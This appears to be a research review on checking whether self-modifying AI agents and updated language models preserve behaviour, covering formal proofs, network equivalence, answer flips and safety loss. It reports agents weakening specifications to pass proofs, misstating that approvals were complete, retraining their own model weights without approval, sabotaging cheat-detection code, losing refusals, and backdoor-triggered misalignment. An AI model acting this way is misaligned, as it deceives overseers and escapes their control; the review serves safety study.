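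A company can avoid needing a gate that judges every program correctly by requiring a proof with each change and having the gate check only the proof, which always takes a finite number of steps. George Necula introduced this idea for ordinary software in 1997 as proof-carrying code. Such a gate rejects the agent above because nobody can supply a valid proof that it is safe. The agent would in fact have been safe once rejected, so the company loses a usable program. Moser and colleagues show that a gate of this kind must miss infinitely many real improvements. These losses are tolerable when the aim is to preserve behavior, because the current version keeps running after a rejection. The proof requirement becomes a logical problem only when the agent has to prove that its successor's own proofs are trustworthy, because Löb's theorem then applies.

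A company can also avoid the theorem by using a language too limited to express every program, such as Amazon's policy language Cedar. According to *Cedar*, the language's rules translate into logic completely enough for an analyst to check that a reorganized set grants exactly the same permissions. The purchasing agent could keep its permissions in such a language even if the rest of its harness were ordinary Python.

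In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from Rice's theorem. He considers a fixed self-modification rule that turns any program into its successor and would break the safety property in some programs. He proves that, under some further conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the rule preserves the property. He concludes that a system can have a lasting certificate of safety only if its behavior has stopped changing.

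The theorem is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because a question with no general method of solution can still have an easy answer for a particular system. Suppose the property is always producing an answer, and the rule makes each successor first run the old program on the input 0. If the result is odd, the successor loops forever. Otherwise it returns the old program's answer plus two. This rule meets Gumbau Mezquita's conditions, because it turns a program that always returns 1 into one that never answers. But if the first program always returns 0, its successors return 2, then 4, then 6. The behavior changes with every modification, yet a one-line induction proves that every version will produce an answer.

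Gumbau Mezquita discusses proof-carrying code as one of several safeguards, and correctly notes that each sacrifices something, such as the agent's freedom to make whatever modifications it likes. Whether an agent that gives up unprovable modifications still counts as "general" is partly a matter of definition, and a company that wants its spending limit to last doesn't need the agent to count as general.

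Moser and colleagues also prove that an agent's measured score can rise while the number of tasks it can solve falls, which is more worrying in practice. This can happen when a gate gets around Rice's theorem by measuring only what each program does within a time limit, because each update can then trade slow successes for fast ones. In their construction, for example, an agent starts by solving all 20 of its tasks, but too slowly for any to count. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another. After ten updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 10, but the agent can solve only 10 of the tasks. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

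### The falling cost of proof

Until recently, the best argument against proving every change was the labor it required. The seL4 operating-system kernel, a major success of software verification, has 8,700 lines of C and about 165,000 lines of proof. When its developers added one feature, repairing the proofs took around a person-year, according to Donaldson.

Language models have quickly changed this because a proof checker can reject their mistakes. Donaldson, who had largely given up on proofs for fuzzing, dates the turning point to the models of late 2025. *RAIN* (2026) found that general-purpose coding agents already did very well on theorems sampled from verified software projects, and that a specialized agent could prove them at lower cost.

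In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of code. Because xv6 runs on several processors at once, the proof had to handle concurrency that simple equivalence checking cannot. The project took 102 days, including the time to build the method, and about 6,000 prompts. Subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not counting rented computers and the researchers' own expert labor. The agents wrote most of the 1.6 million lines of proof and supporting definitions, and the work uncovered ten bugs in the kernel.

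Kaashoek and Zeldovich's proof describes the compiled program byte by byte, so almost any edit to the source breaks it. They moved to a new version of the source 26 times and could measure the effort for 25 of those updates. The median update took an agent 35 minutes and two prompts, and all 25 together used 1.8% of the project's agent time. Many of them only moved code to new addresses, so they are not comparable to the new feature in seL4. But the slowest update, which added a check to the source and changed what had to be proved, still took only 12.2 hours.

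Smaller projects have become cheap as well:

- Kappelmann, Schäffeler and colleagues (2026), in *Just Type It in Isabelle!*, had an agent formalize the correctness proof of an algorithm that decides which type labels to print. It produced about 2,000 lines for roughly $140, without the researchers writing any of the formal proof themselves.
- *Vero* (2026) measured what it costs agents to build whole code repositories along with their proofs. The best one, based on GPT-5.5, spent about $106 for each repository it completed, and the others $182 to $464. These amounts are rough, because more than half of the spending is estimated.

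At these prices, a company could afford to prove properties of an agent's most important parts. A payment function of a few lines is far smaller than xv6, and the 20,000-line core of a system like Exo is about three times the size of xv6. Donaldson is less hopeful about fully automatic checking. An agent can repair a fragile proof or suggest the missing fact about a loop, but it cannot reduce the number of states a program can be in.

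### What the proof leaves out

As proofs take less effort to produce, more of the risk lies in the statements being proved. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!*, every proof passed the checker, but human reviewers kept finding theorems that did not match what the researchers had meant. One mismatch remained after repeated requests to fix it. Late in their project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent whether all the work was complete. They learned that the theorem about recovering files after a crash was empty because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full.

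Agents can also make a proof easier by weakening the specification it has to meet. Early in the xv6 project, agents sometimes changed a function's specification to suit the proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich responded by keeping specifications and proofs in separate files, to make clear which files an agent working on a proof should not edit. A company would do better to put the specification in the protected verification layer.

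The people who approve the specification also have a lot to read. The main theorem about xv6 depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, not counting the description of the processor. That is about two-thirds the length of the kernel. But those definitions can stay the same through many versions of the code, so reviewers don't have to start again after each change.

Some faults survive because nobody wrote down the property they violate. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that agents wrote and proved correct. One data-encoding program worked for only one of the settings it was supposed to support. Another program used its inputs in the wrong order when deriving a secret key, yet it passed every proof the specification required.

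Equivalence checking doesn't require a written specification because the old version serves as one, but this makes the old version's faults into requirements. If the purchasing agent's guard has always counted days in UTC when the company meant New York time, an equivalent guard will too, and a corrected version will fail the check. Amazon's engineers had thought the milliseconds were pointless, but restored them because existing customers' permissions could depend on them. Keeping the old behavior is often the right decision, but the proof tool cannot determine when it is.

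A proof about the harness also does not extend to the language model inside it. A solver can treat the model as a placeholder that might return anything, and prove that no reply can move money without passing the guard. But it cannot prove that the model will honestly describe an order to the person it asks for approval. That depends on the model's weights, and comparing weights is a different problem from comparing code.

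## Why checking two neural networks for the same behavior is harder

Suppose the company with the purchasing agent replaces the agent's language model with a newer version and leaves the harness unchanged. The company would like to compare the two models the way a solver compares two versions of the guard, to check whether the new one describes orders as honestly and questions the same odd invoices.

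Equivalence checkers for code depend on things that neural networks lack. A programmer can specify what a currency converter should return, but nobody has specified what a particular neuron should do, and often no short description would fit it. A tool can pair up the functions of two programs, but neurons in the same position in two separately trained networks may respond to quite different things. Further training also usually shifts every output of a network a little, while the people training it want some outputs to change a lot.

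### Weaker definitions of "the same"

Researchers therefore try to prove weaker statements. Many networks output a list of scores, one for each possible answer. Two networks are ε-equivalent on a region of inputs if their scores differ by less than ε for every input in that region. They are top-1 equivalent if, for each input, both networks give their highest score to the same answer.

Neither property implies the other. Suppose a small network scores two options for each order, and ε is 0.05:

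| Order | Old network | New network | Within ε? | Same top answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ask 0.51, buy 0.49 | ask 0.49, buy 0.51 | Yes | No |
| B | ask 0.60, buy 0.40 | ask 0.95, buy 0.05 | No | Yes |

If the agent acts on the top answer, order A is the dangerous one, although its scores barely moved.

Both properties are hard to prove. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) showed that deciding top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete for a common type of network, as earlier work had shown for ε-equivalence. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running both networks on it. But in the worst case, every known method of proving that no counterexample exists takes exponentially longer as the networks grow. Each neuron in these networks passes on its value if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero, so a hundred neurons can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations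 of these two states.

### Following the difference through both networks

*ReluDiff* (2020) made ε-equivalence easier to prove by pairing each neuron with its counterpart in the other network and tracking how far apart their values can be. Suppose two paired neurons receive the same input, which lies between 0 and 1. The old one multiplies it by 2 and the new one by 2.1. Analyzing the networks separately gives a range of 0 to 2 for the old value and 0 to 2.1 for the new one, which only guarantees that the two values are within 2.1 of each other. Tracking the difference directly guarantees that they are within 0.1.

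In the next layer, the difference has two sources: the difference so far, multiplied by the old weight, and the change in the weight, multiplied by the new network's value. If the old weight is 3 and the new one 3.1, the results differ by at most

3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2.1 = 0.51.

The separate ranges, 0 to 6 and 0 to 6.51, would allow a difference as large as 6.51. The advantage of tracking the difference is clearest when the two networks are identical. The tracked difference then stays at zero through every layer, as an example in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) shows, whereas errors accumulate when the networks are analyzed separately.

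Tracking the difference still involves some approximation. When a tool cannot determine whether a neuron's value will be positive or negative, it uses a range that is slightly too wide. If the final range exceeds ε, the tool can split the region of inputs in half and repeat the check on each half. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, 2020) tightened the approximations and produced proofs up to 1,000 times faster than the best earlier tool.

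On one set of 701 questions about networks that read handwritten digits, Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, proved ε-equivalence in 352 cases, while a leading general-purpose verifier proved it in 175. The new version of each network lacked 5% of the old one's neurons.

A second set is closer to ordinary updates, because Teuber and colleagues removed some of the weights and then trained the networks further. Each of the 3,200 questions covered one image and slight variations on it, such as every pixel getting a little lighter or darker. With two minutes per question, VeryDiff proved equivalence in 484 cases, found counterexamples in 310, and left about three-quarters undecided.

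### The distance to a language model

The largest network in those experiments had 784 inputs and three layers of 1,024 neurons, or about 2.9 million weights. A small language model with 8 billion weights is about 2,750 times as large, and the leading models are larger still. Work from 2026 has done more to extend the approach to other kinds of networks than to larger ones. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026) extended it to convolutional layers, which process images, and to neurons with smoother activation functions. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) handled networks with some neurons removed, but tested its tool on small images and aircraft collision warnings.

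Teuber and colleagues found that tracking differences helped less as the two networks' weights grew more different, and less with four hidden layers than with two. Language models have dozens of layers. The proofs also treat the weights as exact numbers, although computers round them. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), tools that check the actual software implementation of a network reach their limit at 64 to 512 neurons.

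Over a wide range of inputs, a better tool may not help, because the networks really do behave differently. Teuber and colleagues tested networks that classify particle collisions against a looser standard, which required the new network to give the same answer only where the old one was sufficiently confident. These networks had at most 160 hidden neurons, so the tool could check much larger regions. It proved the property in 77 of 1,600 cases and found counterexamples in 1,427. Many of those disagreements are unsurprising because some of the new networks had become much less accurate, but the results still show that a strict guarantee seldom survives this kind of change.

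Li and colleagues also relax the standard, requiring the two networks' outputs to stay within ε of each other on only a certain share of inputs. A strict test fails both a network that deviates on 0.5% of inputs and one that deviates on 10%, but their certificate can distinguish the two. However, it measures the share by volume, counting all parts of the input region equally. If the company's real orders cluster in one small corner, the new network could be wrong about most of them and still pass.

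The available proofs for language models cover only parts of a model. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) gives computer-checked error bounds for individual weight matrices, but they apply only to the linear parts of the model. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) translates language models into a simpler kind of machine, but the translation takes too much computation for practical models, so the paper offers a statistical comparison instead.

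A company can check for the same behavior far more effectively when the weights stay the same and only the code that runs them changes. Zhan, Xia and Hu (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, compared the same models in two software libraries. The libraries can differ in how they run a model. For example, one might store a table of weights with its rows and columns exchanged, or combine several steps into one. Their tool matches the intermediate results, proposes rules for converting one form into the other, and then checks each rule. It established equivalence for correct pairs with a practical amount of computation, detected 10 of 13 known faults, and found eight previously unknown ones, which developers confirmed. For some steps the tool could only test a rule on random inputs, so the result is not always a full proof. Still, if an agent moves its model to faster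 software, a company can check that change quite thoroughly, even when nobody could check a change to the weights.

### Right answers that turn wrong

Companies usually judge a new model by its average score, which can hide a lot of movement. Suppose the old model solves 90% of 1,000 purchasing tasks and the new one solves 92%:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
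| Old model wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The score rises from 90% to 92% because 5% of the tasks flip from wrong to right and 3% flip from right to wrong. Researchers call the second group negative flips. The same two scores could also occur with no negative flips, or with negative flips on 8% of the tasks if the new model failed only at tasks the old one could do. Anyone who relied on the old model for the tasks that flipped to wrong is worse off, even if the average score rises.

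Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured negative flips in five updates of language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model always output its most probable next word, so random variation between runs could not cause a flip. The last three columns give the share of the old model's right answers that the new model got wrong.

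| Update | Change in exam score | Exam questions | School mathematics | Short programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 points | 29.3% | 2.6% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | 8.1% | 10.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | 23.6% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | 4.2% | 11.7% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | 4.9% | 12.9% |

In the first row, 365 of 1,245 right exam answers turned wrong even though the overall score went up. The exam figures probably overstate how much knowledge the models lost. The models had to answer multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, and the old versions got only 28% to 42% right, so some of their right answers must have been lucky guesses. The answers that changed were concentrated among those the old model had been least sure of.

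That explanation works less well for programs, where the old model's confidence poorly predicted which results would flip. Scores on short programming tasks rose in all five updates, yet each new model failed at least a tenth of the tasks its predecessor had solved. These results may be the most relevant ones for an agent that edits its own code. The models are small and no longer recent, so current ones may flip less often.

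According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), a model is more likely to flip its answer when its best answer has only a small lead over the next best, because a slight shift can reverse their order. Developers can reduce these flips by training the new model to imitate the old one's answers, combining several models, or keeping the old model running and choosing between the two answers, according to the summary in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026).

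Sheng and Lu tried a version of the last method, sending the 10% of requests that looked riskiest back to the old model. When they chose these requests by comparing the two models, this repaired 27% to 31% of the negative flips in three trials. But the old model also failed at some tasks the new one could do, and only one trial showed a clear overall gain, of 1.8 points.

### Fine-tuning and retraining

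Fine-tuning a network, which continues training from the old weights, is like making a small edit to a program, while retraining it from random weights is like rewriting the program.

Fine-tuning makes the two versions easier to compare. The neurons stay in the same places, so a tool like VeryDiff can pair them. Developers can also mix the old and new weights. According to *RAGFlip* (2026), Schumann and colleagues proposed this method in 2024 to reduce negative flips while keeping the gains. After retraining from scratch, there is no reason to expect neuron 12 in one network to correspond to neuron 12 in the other. Even two networks that compute exactly the same thing can have their neurons in a different order, and subtracting one set of weights from the other would then show a large difference even though the networks behave identically.

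A small change in a network's weights can cause a large change in its behavior, because each layer can enlarge the difference it receives. If 30 layers each doubled the difference, it would grow about a billionfold. Trained networks seldom amplify differences that much, but when two answers are nearly tied, a tiny shift can change which one the network outputs.

Compression is a good test of whether two models with the same score behave the same way, because it typically just stores each weight with fewer digits and teaches the model nothing new. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original on a set of tasks. The two models had identical scores in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they didn't get exactly the same tasks right.

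Singh also compared two compressed versions of the same model on 1,000 mathematics problems. Only the first version was right on 9.1% of the problems, and only the second on 8.5%, so their scores differed by just 0.58 points even though they disagreed on almost 18% of the problems. This was the most extreme of eight such comparisons. In five of the eight, changing only the sample of text used to adjust the compression reversed which version scored higher.

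The more two models disagree, the more tasks it takes to confirm even that their scores are close. Let p be the share of tasks that only one of the two models gets right, and m the margin. Under Singh's usual settings (a 5% error level, and an 80% chance of confirming scores that are truly equal), the number of tasks needed is about

6.18 × p / m².

With p at 17.66% and a margin of two percentage points, the comparison would have needed 2,730 tasks, nearly three times as many as it used. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had stated a margin in advance. Scores also depend on the scoring program. In a separate trial, changing how the program extracted the final answer raised an unaltered model's score from 23.2% to 56.6%.

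Researchers disagree about whether the amount a model's output probabilities have changed predicts the effect of fine-tuning. Sheng and Lu cite two papers from 2025 on this question. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found that such a measure predicts forgetting well, but Howard Chen and colleagues found it inconsistent.

Models with similar test scores can also differ greatly in what they have learned. In a 2019 experiment, Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen fine-tuned the same language model, BERT, 100 times on the same data. The runs differed only in random details, such as the order of the examples. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. The researchers then tried sentence pairs that the standard test hardly covered, including pairs that swapped the subject and object. For example, "The doctor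 visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The models' accuracy on these swapped pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

Retraining a network from scratch can also change its behavior in ways that a standard test misses. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues reported in 2020 that image networks trained from different random starting points scored almost the same on ordinary photographs but varied much more on some kinds of degraded photographs, such as pixelated ones. They called this underspecification because many networks can fit the same training data and score about equally well on the test.

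I don't know of a study that directly compares how well fine-tuning and retraining preserve a language model's behavior. Sheng and Lu label three of their five updates minor and two as changes of generation. The minor updates lost 27% to 29% of the right exam answers, and the other two lost 25% and 29%, so the two groups differed little. But we can't tell from the labels how each company trained its models. Fine-tuning still seems safer to me, mostly because it gives people better ways to compare the two versions.

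The company could test the behavior it cares about directly. But even if the new model describes 3,000 randomly chosen orders honestly, by the rule of three it might still misdescribe about one order in 1,000. If the model's maker supplies it to many companies that together use it ten million times a day, that would be about 10,000 misleading descriptions a day.

### Looking inside both models

Comparing the internals of two models might reveal a change that nobody thought to test for. As a language model reads text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A crosscoder is another network, trained to reconstruct the activations of both models from a shared dictionary of patterns. For example, one pattern might become active when the text concerns refunds. If a pattern helps reconstruct only one model's activations, it may point to a difference in behavior. But it might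 also have nothing to do with the behavior, so researchers strengthen or suppress the pattern and check whether the model's answers change.

A crosscoder doesn't need matching neurons, so it can also compare models that were developed independently. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses one to compare Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which come from different companies. The crosscoder learned from 100 million pairs of activations, taken while both models processed the same text.

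In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) tested an improved version on ten models with known changes and 1 to 9 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, for example, and others misbehaved broadly after training on a narrow task. The method reliably found patterns that caused the new behavior, and the researchers could use these patterns to reduce it. The method did better than comparable methods that use a dictionary of patterns and about as well as methods that don't.

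These results are useful when a comparison finds a difference, but finding none proves little. Kassem and colleagues developed their method because earlier crosscoders struggled with narrow fine-tuning, which changes a model's behavior in only a few situations. A purchasing agent that had learned one false rule about store credit would be an example. The researchers also knew in their tests that each model had changed, and how. After an ordinary update, nobody knows all the changes in advance, so nobody can tell how many the method has missed.

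A crosscoder also learns only from the text it is given. The comparison of Llama and Qwen used activations from a middle layer of each model as it processed web pages and chat conversations. If a new model misdescribes an order only when the invoice is in euros and the supplier has missed a delivery, a general collection of text may never activate the pattern responsible. The crosscoder also reconstructs the activations only approximately, so the difference could lie in the part it leaves out.

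## What happens to safety behavior when trained agents update themselves

A company that can't prove two models behave alike can still measure how an update affects a particular behavior. Several research groups have done this for agents that update themselves, focusing on safety behavior such as refusing harmful requests and protecting private records.

### Better at the work, worse at refusing

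Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents that changed their own weights, memory, tools or workflow. They use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads to unintended harmful outcomes without an attacker or deliberately harmful training data.

Researchers tested how weight changes affect safety in models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which one model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. They gave each model standard sets of harmful requests before and after this self-training and counted the safe responses. Every model became less safe, and so did a 70-billion-parameter model trained on planning tasks from AgentGen, a system that generates its own practice environments. Safety fell even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

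Shao and colleagues ran the self-training themselves to see when the loss occurred, training two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and testing them every ten. The share of safe responses declined gradually throughout the run. Some of the Absolute Zero models had started from base models, which lack most of the usual safety training, so these results alone are weak evidence of how self-training would affect a thoroughly trained assistant. However, the AgentGen model started from an ordinary assistant, Llama 3.1.

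The same problem occurs when people choose the training data. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on a popular set of harmless instructions, and the share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Qi and colleagues later argued that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, such as "I can't help with that", which would make it easy to weaken. Shao and colleagues think this may explain part of their result.

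They also tested SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practicing on tasks chosen from its recent failures. On RiOSWorld, a safety test for such agents, it became clearly less safe in most risk categories after self-training. In the examples they describe, the self-trained agent followed harmful instructions that the original agent refused, and clicked links to phishing sites that the original avoided.

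An agent can lose safety behavior without any change to its weights. SE-Agent, a coding agent built on a model with 480 billion parameters, spent three rounds fixing software bugs and writing down strategies that had worked. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and produced working harmful code for 20.6% of them, up from 0.6%. The baseline agent had no strategies in its prompt, so the comparison doesn't show whether the advice itself caused the change or whether any long text about getting code to work would have had the same effect.

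In another experiment, a customer-service agent kept a memory of past conversations and the ratings customers gave. Shao and colleagues tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its safety stayed about the same until round 60, then collapsed. The logs showed that shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. The purchasing agent could learn a similar lesson if a manager praised it for a fast delivery on an order where it had skipped an approval.

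Changes to workflow produced the least obvious failure. An optimizer spent 20 rounds improving how an agent wrote short programs, and the best workflow generated three answers independently and combined them. When the request was for malicious software, the combining step tended to favor the most detailed answer, which was often the most harmful. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

Eight models each handled 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair invited the agent to write a tool, and the second reused that tool where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. This shows that agents often write and reuse tools carelessly, but it doesn't show that they became more careless over time, because there was no earlier, safer version to compare with.

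### How much simple repairs recovered

Shao and colleagues tried two simple repairs. For the memory, they told the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules. For the workflow, they told the combining step to pay attention to safety. The last column below gives the share of the original loss that each repair undid.

| What had changed | Measure | Before | After | With the repair | Loss undone |
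|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Memory | Harmful code produced | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% | 38% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |
| Workflow | Harmful code produced | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% | 20% |

A short round of safety training after the self-training raised one Absolute Zero model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

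A warning worked better against malicious tools from the internet. When agents considered software projects with hidden malicious code, even the most careful model refused only 7.3% of them. When prompted to assess each project's safety first, it refused 69%. The remaining 31% would still enter the agent's toolset, and later versions would inherit them.

### Separating self-modification from chance

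An agent that leaks a private record after 50 updates might also have leaked it before any updates. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate failures caused by self-modification from those already present by pairing every self-modifying agent with a twin that could not modify itself.

Both agents work as a personal assistant for a fictional user whose emails, calendar, bank records and medical appointments fill 89 files. The weights stay fixed. In each of 48 sequences, the self-modifying agent first does five ordinary tasks and may revise one part of its harness: its standing instructions, its memory procedures, or its tools and written skills. Das and colleagues then switch off self-modification and give both agents five tasks that test safety. They attribute a failure to self-modification only if three conditions hold:

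1. The modified agent breaks a safety rule.
2. Its twin does the same task without breaking one.
3. A separate model, reading the records, gives a score of at least 4 out of 5 for how clearly the failure traces back to an earlier self-modification.

There were 720 tests across three models and three parts of the harness. The modified agents completed 47.2% of the tasks, compared with 35.7% for their twins. They also failed 43.9% of the safety tests, while the twins failed none.

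The zero is less impressive than it looks because Das and colleagues used an automatic search that rewrote each task up to five times to find cases where the modified agent failed and its twin didn't. They compare this to red teaming, in which testers look for failures, and acknowledge that the runs it found may not be typical.

The full set of tasks tried during the search is more informative. In 3,435 attempts each, the modified agents failed 1,105 times (32.2%) and their twins failed 833 times (24.3%). Only the modified agent failed in 514 cases, and only the twin failed in 242. These two numbers should be about equal if self-modification made no difference, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the 242 cases show how often two runs differ for other reasons, and perhaps half of the 514 would have happened without self-modification. When a modified agent fails a test and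 its twin doesn't, that is weak evidence that an update caused the failure, unless something else connects the two. The rates also come from tasks that the search had been steering toward failure.

In some cases, the link between an agent's self-written instructions and its later behavior is easy to see. One agent wrote into its standing instructions that when approval was needed, it should assume the standard delegation limits applied and note the source of authority. Later, the user asked it to tell a vendor's coordinator that a record was still pending, but the agent prepared a packet stating that internal approvals were complete and that the contract was worth $185,000 a year. A purchasing agent with that instruction would stop asking about large orders, even though nobody had changed its guard.

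Other agents turned a useful step in one task into a rule for every task. After some insurance paperwork, one agent instructed itself to always include the user's full member ID in such documents, and it later put the ID in a note to a friend about dinner. In that test, however, the user had asked the agent to include the ID. Some of the tests therefore measure whether an agent will refuse its user's request, and people may disagree about whether it should.

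Each sequence has only five tasks of self-modification, and an agent could change only one part of its harness at a time. Comparing agents with their twins shows only that self-modification as a whole made the difference. Das and colleagues note that attributing the difference to a particular update would require a twin that differed from the agent in that update alone.

They also tested whether a monitor could catch the failures by reading the agent's written reasoning. On 192 held-back records from one model, Kimi K2.5, it flagged 56 of 79 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures from changed instructions or memory but only 55% of those from changed tools. One agent had written a tool that removed private details only if the caller requested it. An agent using such a tool can reason sensibly and still leak the details, because the fault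 is in the tool's code.

### A repair that replaced the model

The agents described so far were meant to improve themselves. In September 2026 the AI security company Irregular reported an experiment in which an agent changed its own model during routine maintenance. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes a system in which one model, stored on the company's own machines, ran both a coding agent and the application it maintained.

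The application translated plain requests into a made-up query language called kelp. Since the model had never seen kelp, the application got every test query wrong. Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect results and asked it to fix this, without mentioning training. The agent could edit the application's code, access the model's weights, use some training tools and deploy a new version. It traced the problem to the model, fine-tuned the model and deployed the new version. From then on, the application and every new instance of the coding agent ran on the new weights.

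Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to training tools and weights, and less likely when there was an obvious fix in the application's code. Capable models sometimes proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training. They were less reliable at completing the whole update.

In further tests, Irregular showed that such an update could store sensitive information in the weights, so the model could repeat it later without access to the original source. An update could also remove a refusal the model had learned. Either change would reach every service that used the model.

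Suppose the purchasing agent's maintainer gets a complaint that the agent misreads French invoices. It fine-tunes the model on a few hundred invoices, and the change that reaches a human reviewer looks like this:

```text
- model: purchasing-v7
+ model: purchasing-v7-invoices
```

This edit changes about as few lines as an edit can, and it addresses the complaint, but it replaces the component that decides how to describe an order to a manager and whether to question an odd invoice. If the maintainer runs on the same model, the maintainer has also replaced part of itself. Irregular points out that training and deploying a model are each normal engineering tasks, and that an agent may be allowed to do both without anyone having approved the combination. The company could require separate approval for any change to the weights, regardless of the size of the task that led to it.

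Agents may soon not need training tools. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that diagnosed its own mistakes and edited its weights directly, in a single conversation. Its accuracy on 490 unfamiliar problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. In one version of the procedure, the model tests each edit on practice problems set aside for that purpose and can undo it. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) extends the idea to agents that act in an environment, and stresses that each edit is explicit, so people can read, test and undo it. But a test on practice problems protects only the skill those problems exercise, and people can learn little about behavior from a list of changed weights.

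### Narrow training with broad effects

The invoice update is worrying partly because training on one task can change a model's behavior on others. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. When asked about other subjects, the fine-tuned model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored.

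On eight questions the researchers selected, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model's behavior broadly worse.

Two comparisons help explain the shift. A model trained on secure code did not show it, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. A second model also did not show it. Its training examples contained the same flawed code, but the requests asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. The assistant's answers were the same as in the original insecure-code examples, but giving them did not deceive anyone.

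In another variation, the assistant wrote flawed code only when a certain marker appeared in the request. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the marker was present, but almost never when it was absent. A company could have tested that model at length on questions without the marker and missed the problem.

A few months later, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model. They broke its activations down into patterns and found the one that most strongly controlled the misbehavior. In the original training text, this pattern was most active in quotations from morally dubious characters. Suppressing it made the fine-tuned model behave better, and strengthening it made a normal model behave worse. On this account, the easiest way for a model to learn to give harmful code is to become more like a character who would give it, which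 also changes how the model responds on other subjects.

A small change to the weights can produce the effect. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues showed this in a 14-billion-parameter model by training an addition to one of its matrices. About 19,000 numbers define the addition, but it changes all of the matrix's roughly 71 million weights.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues then tried to teach a model to give bad medical advice and nothing else. This worked only if they also penalized the model during training for changing its answers on other subjects. When they removed the penalty and kept training, the model drifted back to general misbehavior. When they compared weight changes of equal size, the one that produced general misbehavior fit the medical examples better than the one that produced only bad medical advice. Limiting how far the weights may move would therefore not keep the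 effects narrow, and might favor the broader change.

Judging an update by its size is risky, because a small number of changed lines, weights or training examples can have a large effect on behavior. Size still matters somewhat. With the same amount of training, Betley and colleagues got much weaker effects from 500 distinct examples than from 6,000. But what the examples imply about the assistant seems to matter at least as much, and a reviewer can judge that only by reading them.

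Shao and colleagues distinguish misevolution from emergent misalignment because nobody had chosen bad training examples in their experiments. A self-training agent might still produce some. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported on a model that knew some ways to cheat on coding tests and then trained on real coding tasks, where cheating earned rewards. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that training had not rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of this wider misbehavior, much as Betley and colleagues had found when requests for insecure code said it was for a security class. An agent that updates its weights on whatever raised its score could likewise learn to cheat, and to misbehave more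 widely, from a single flaw in its tests.

### Holding safety steady from cycle to cycle

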